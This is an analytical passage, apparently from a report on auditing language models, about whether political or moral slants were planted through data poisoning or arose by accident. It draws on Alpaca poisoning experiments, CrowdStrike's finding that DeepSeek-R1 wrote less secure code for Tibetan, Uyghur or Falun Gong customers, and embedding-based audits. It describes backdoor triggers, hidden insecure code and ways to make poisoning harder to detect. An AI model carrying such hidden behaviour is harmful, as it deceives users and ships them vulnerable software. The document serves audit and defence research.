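### Slants in a model that nobody poisoned

An auditor who compared Trump with Biden in the clean Alpaca would suspect someone had poisoned the model against Trump. The next table shows why, and what the same auditor would see after an attack on Biden. Yan and colleagues measured Trump's rate only in the first and last models, so the middle rows are based on the assumption that it stayed about the same.

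| Model that the auditor receives | Negative about Biden | Negative about Trump | Politician who looks targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0% | 35.5% | Trump |
| 26 poisoned examples about Biden | 26% | about 36% | Trump |
| 52 poisoned examples | 40% | about 36% | Unclear |
| 520 poisoned examples | 44.5% | 36.0% | Perhaps Biden |

Even in the last row, the 8.5-point gap between the two men has a standard error of about 5, so it could be due to chance. With 26 poisoned examples, the comparison would still point to the wrong politician.

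The moral topics are more misleading. In the model poisoned against abortion, 32.0 per cent of answers about abortion were negative, compared with 54.6 per cent about censorship and 30.5 per cent about capital punishment, so the true target ranked only second of ten topics. If the other nine topics stand in for inputs without the concept, the clean model's Δ for censorship is 43 points, while the poisoned model's Δ for abortion is 18. OpenAI was easier to pick out, because the poisoned model criticised it in 72.0 per cent of answers and the next company, Anthropic, in 15.4 per cent.

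A high negative rate is also not necessarily unfair. Questions about censorship may invite criticism, and many people would consider a critical answer a good one. Yan and colleagues did not trace the cause of the clean model's leanings. One likely source is its teacher, text-davinci-003, which was negative about Biden, OpenAI and abortion in 0.5, 4.5 and 11.5 per cent of its answers, close to Alpaca's rates. But similar pre-training text could also explain the resemblance.

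Subtracting the clean model's rates would identify Biden as the trigger, but usually only the builder can train a clean model. Someone who downloads a finished model has to compare it with other companies' models, as in the RAVEN audit, and those models have their own biases.

### Five criteria and their limits

To judge whether a slant was planted, auditors could also examine the intent of whoever trained the model or supplied the data, where the data came from, whether the slant stops sharply at the edge of the subject, whether it departs from an earlier version's behavior, and whether it was concealed.

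Intent comes closest to what people mean by "planted", but it covers too much. Developers deliberately train models to refuse questions about building weapons, which ties a behaviour to a topic, yet nobody calls that a backdoor. A backdoor seems to require something more, such as harming or deceiving users. Intent also leaves no distinct mark in the weights, because training on a critical answer about Biden changes the model in the same way whether a saboteur or a sincere critic wrote it. A builder may also intend one behaviour and get another as a side effect, so an auditor has to consider each behaviour separately.

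Records of where the data came from are often the best evidence that an outside attacker planted a trigger. They could show, for example, that one contributor supplied 520 of the 527 questions about Biden and that the answers all lean one way. Min and colleagues name data lineage and fine-tuning records as evidence that could distinguish manipulation from accident. But such records show who supplied an answer, not why. A campaign group might contribute hundreds of critical answers that its members believe. Alpaca's original answers all came from one model, text-davinci-003, so a complete record would trace any slant in them to that model, with no attacker involved.

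The planted slants had small spillover, so a sharp boundary may suggest a planted trigger, but ordinary slants can have sharp boundaries too. Clean Alpaca was negative about censorship in 52.2 per cent of answers and about freedom of speech, which is close to its opposite, in 8.1 per cent. A sharp boundary is better evidence of a planted trigger when the boundary is arbitrary. Opinions about politicians differ for many reasons, but nothing in ordinary text explains why a model would write careless code for requests dated 1 January 2027 and sound code for requests dated the day before.

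A related sign of a planted trigger is an arbitrary link between the trigger and the behaviour. Criticism is natural in answers about a politician, but an extra print statement is not natural in Python code. This sign can also fail, because emergent misalignment can link a subject to unrelated bad behaviour.

Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before a training stage, shows when a slant arrived but not why, because innocently one-sided data would move the model just as poisoned data would. Small shifts also occur through ordinary differences in training. When Yan and colleagues trained clean 7-billion-parameter Alpaca models, 6.0 per cent of answers about OpenAI were negative with full tuning and 3.0 per cent with LoRA. For abortion, the figures were 10.0 and 12.5 per cent. A slant already in the pre-training data would be in every checkpoint, so the comparison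 would not reveal it.

A backdoor is concealed, unlike a published policy such as a refusal that gives its reason. But developers can't disclose slants they don't know about, so an undisclosed slant could be planted or accidental. The training data may not show which. Min and colleagues included their balanced control answers to make their backdoor harder to detect, but a well-meaning developer could add the same examples to keep a fine-tuned model useful for general questions.

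All five criteria are harder to apply when the builder is the suspect, because it can withhold or doctor the training data and checkpoints and describe its intentions however it likes. An outside auditor can still run behavioural tests and examine any released weights. If the model descends from another company's public model, the auditor can also use that parent as a checkpoint the suspect never controlled. Laws and leaked documents may reveal a motive to plant a slant, but a motive alone does not prove that anyone planted one.

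### Code that worsens for some customers

Several released models behave differently depending on a political subject or a named person. The US security company CrowdStrike reported one much-discussed case in a November 2025 blog post, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. The company tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights to rule out the effects of any filter in DeepSeek's app or API.

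The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks across ten areas of security. They added one of 121 combinations of customer and political context to the system message, such as a financial institution based in Tibet or an organisation run by the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Each model received every combination of task and context five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also scored, this model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

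With no trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though the rounded figures give 43 per cent. It also reports that R1's code was significantly less secure when the system message mentioned the Falun Gong or the Uyghurs. R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied.

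Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, objected that CrowdStrike might have picked its worst results, since the 27.2 per cent came from one very specific scenario. A rough calculation supports the objection. Each combination had 250 answers, so the gap of 8.2 points is a little over two standard errors if the answers are independent. Among about 120 combinations, one or two gaps that large would appear by chance. The 45 per cent refusal rate is much stronger evidence, because it is far too large for sampling error to explain.

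CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to assess the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the insecure code might be an unintended effect of training the model to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training might have taught the model to associate the Falun Gong or the Uyghurs with something bad, and the association might then have led to worse code, as a form of emergent misalignment.

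The closest follow-up on newer models is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, a US government contractor. The report advises the government to ban Chinese models and promotes the company's own testing work. In May 2026, Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the technical appendix, the researchers could score only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That is about 200 scored runs per model, spread over eight tasks and 27 trigger conditions, whereas CrowdStrike had 250 answers for a single condition.

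The headline result concerns American customers, not subjects sensitive in China. With a system message stating that the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose by 130 per cent. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports smaller increases for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which Booz Allen's chart puts at 5 and 20 per cent respectively. Kimi K2.5 did not change and had the lowest score of the five models. Claude's score fell by 18 per cent. Booz Allen treats this as a good sign, but Δ would register it too, because it is also a change tied to a named customer.

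Booz Allen states that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It also tried to show that the refusals were political by pairing requests about China with matching ones about Russia, such as detecting hackers who work for each state. According to its appendix, every Chinese model always refused the China version and accepted the Russia version. But its chart of refusals on such China-related tasks shows average rates between 2 and 80 per cent across the five models, which contradicts the claim of universal refusal. Two of the China prompts in its list, a whistleblowing app and a messaging service for Uyghurs abroad, have no Russian counterpart. The paired design is sound, but the results need independent replication before they can count as strong evidence.

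### Chatbots that avoid certain subjects

Independent evidence on answers to political questions comes from Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*. They asked eight models or services the same questions and measured how far each one's answers stood from the rest. One measure converts every answer into an embedding and averages its distance from the other models' answers:

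$$
\delta(q, M_j) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq j} \text{dist}\left(e^{(j)}, e^{(k)}\right)
$$

Here *q* is a question, *K* is the number of models and *e*⁽ʲ⁾ is the embedding of model *j*'s answer. The other measure has a language model score each answer for evasiveness, refusal and framing, and compares the target model's score with the median score of the other models.

One test used 50 questions that might embarrass Meta. Meta's own chatbot, which runs on Llama 4, deviated clearly in nearly all five categories, while the openly released Llama 4 did not. The difference probably came from something added to the chatbot, perhaps extra training, a system prompt or a filter. Only extra training would put the behaviour into the model itself, and an external filter is not a backdoor in the model.

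This method shares a weakness with RAVEN, since it finds the model that differs from the others but has no standard for the right answer. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that most of their comparison models are Western and that a different set could give different results. They recommend treating each model in the set as the target in turn, to check whether any of the controls are outliers themselves.

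A slant can also favour a person. Uren points to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk's link to xAI suggests a motive, but it doesn't show whether anyone trained Grok to flatter him or whether the flattery was a by-product of other instructions.

### DeepSeek-R1 under three tests

DeepSeek-R1 is the best case to examine closely, because both CrowdStrike and Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested it, and its builder is the suspect.

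The entity-swap test keeps the request the same and changes the subject. Arbabi and Kerschbaum approximated it with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on subjects sensitive in US politics. R1 on DeepSeek's own service deviated strongly from the other models on the Chinese subjects but not at all on the American ones, which rules out a general bias against political topics. CrowdStrike ran a closer swap by asking R1 to build a website for different groups. Every version for a Uyghur community had severe security flaws, and 35 per cent of them stored passwords with insecure hashing or none. The versions for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

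Two other results make it harder to tell a planted trigger from ordinary bias. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that in CrowdStrike's tests, code for the militant group Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as it otherwise would have. Western governments also condemn that group, so the trigger may be closer to an organisation the model has learned to disapprove of than to an enemy of the Chinese state. In the audit by Arbabi and Kerschbaum, R1 also deviated on questions about censorship by Meta, which have nothing to do with China. If DeepSeek trained the model to avoid talk of Chinese censorship, this could be spillover from that training. The swap test shows that R1's behaviour depends on the subject, but the range of subjects is wider than a simple political blacklist would suggest.

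The checkpoint test would ideally compare R1 with the model DeepSeek trained it from, but the published evidence offers only substitutes. DeepSeek also released smaller models, made by training existing models on R1's answers. CrowdStrike tested one based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama and found largely the same pattern as in R1, often in a more extreme form. If the original Llama does not behave this way, the slant must have come from R1's answers. CrowdStrike compared R1 with a 70-billion-parameter Western model but did not say whether it was the same Llama.

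Arbabi and Kerschbaum ran a controlled version of this experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of answers from R1's evasive hosted version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with R1 supplying 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. As R1's share rose, the model's answers on Chinese subjects moved further from those of its peers, and the shift was detectable after a single pass through the data. A developer who trained on R1's answers because they were cheap and fluent could therefore acquire the slant without knowing it. An auditor who found it could correctly report a departure from the earlier checkpoint, but would be wrong to call it an attack by the developer.

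The second substitute compares two copies of R1 itself, and the evidence conflicts. Arbabi and Kerschbaum found that R1 as hosted by Amazon did not deviate on the Chinese subjects, which suggests that the behaviour comes from something DeepSeek adds to its own service. CrowdStrike, however, got its refusals from the raw weights and concluded that they must be part of the model.

Both can be true, because the studies used different prompts. CrowdStrike requested code for named groups, while Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked political questions in ten categories, so a strong reaction to one group might not show up in their overall result. Their judge-based score is also a median over questions, so a model that dodged 40 of 100 questions and answered the other 60 much as its peers did would score zero. The embedding measure is an average, so it should still rise. Running CrowdStrike's prompts on both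 hosted versions would show how much of the behaviour comes from the weights and how much from the service.

The provenance test can't be completed because it needs DeepSeek's training data. Chinese law requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so the authorities may have some of the answers. R1's reasoning trace, the text it writes before it answers, provides indirect evidence. Given a Falun Gong request, R1 wrote in its trace that helping "might be against policies", planned the code in detail anyway, and then refused in one line. The plan shows that it could do the task. Booz Allen reports that in a similar case DeepSeek V4-Pro cited the Chinese ban on the movement in its trace as a reason to decline. Reasoning traces don't always accurately show what drives a model's answer, but these two are consistent with the models having learned a rule in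 training.

On this evidence, DeepSeek probably trained R1 to avoid some Chinese political subjects, so the refusals would be planted. It is less clear whether they count as a backdoor, because Das and colleagues' definition requires the behaviour to be hidden, and this policy is legally required and partly visible. The public rules make R1's caution unsurprising, but a user who receives only "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request" isn't told why.

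The insecure code is hidden, since the user receives working software and no warning, and it would be a serious backdoor if anyone had intended it. CrowdStrike suggested that it is a side effect of political training, which is still the simplest explanation. DeepSeek's training files could show whether it was intended. The behaviour is a backdoor if the files pair requests from Uyghur or Tibetan customers with deliberately flawed code, and an accident if they contain only refusals and approved political answers.
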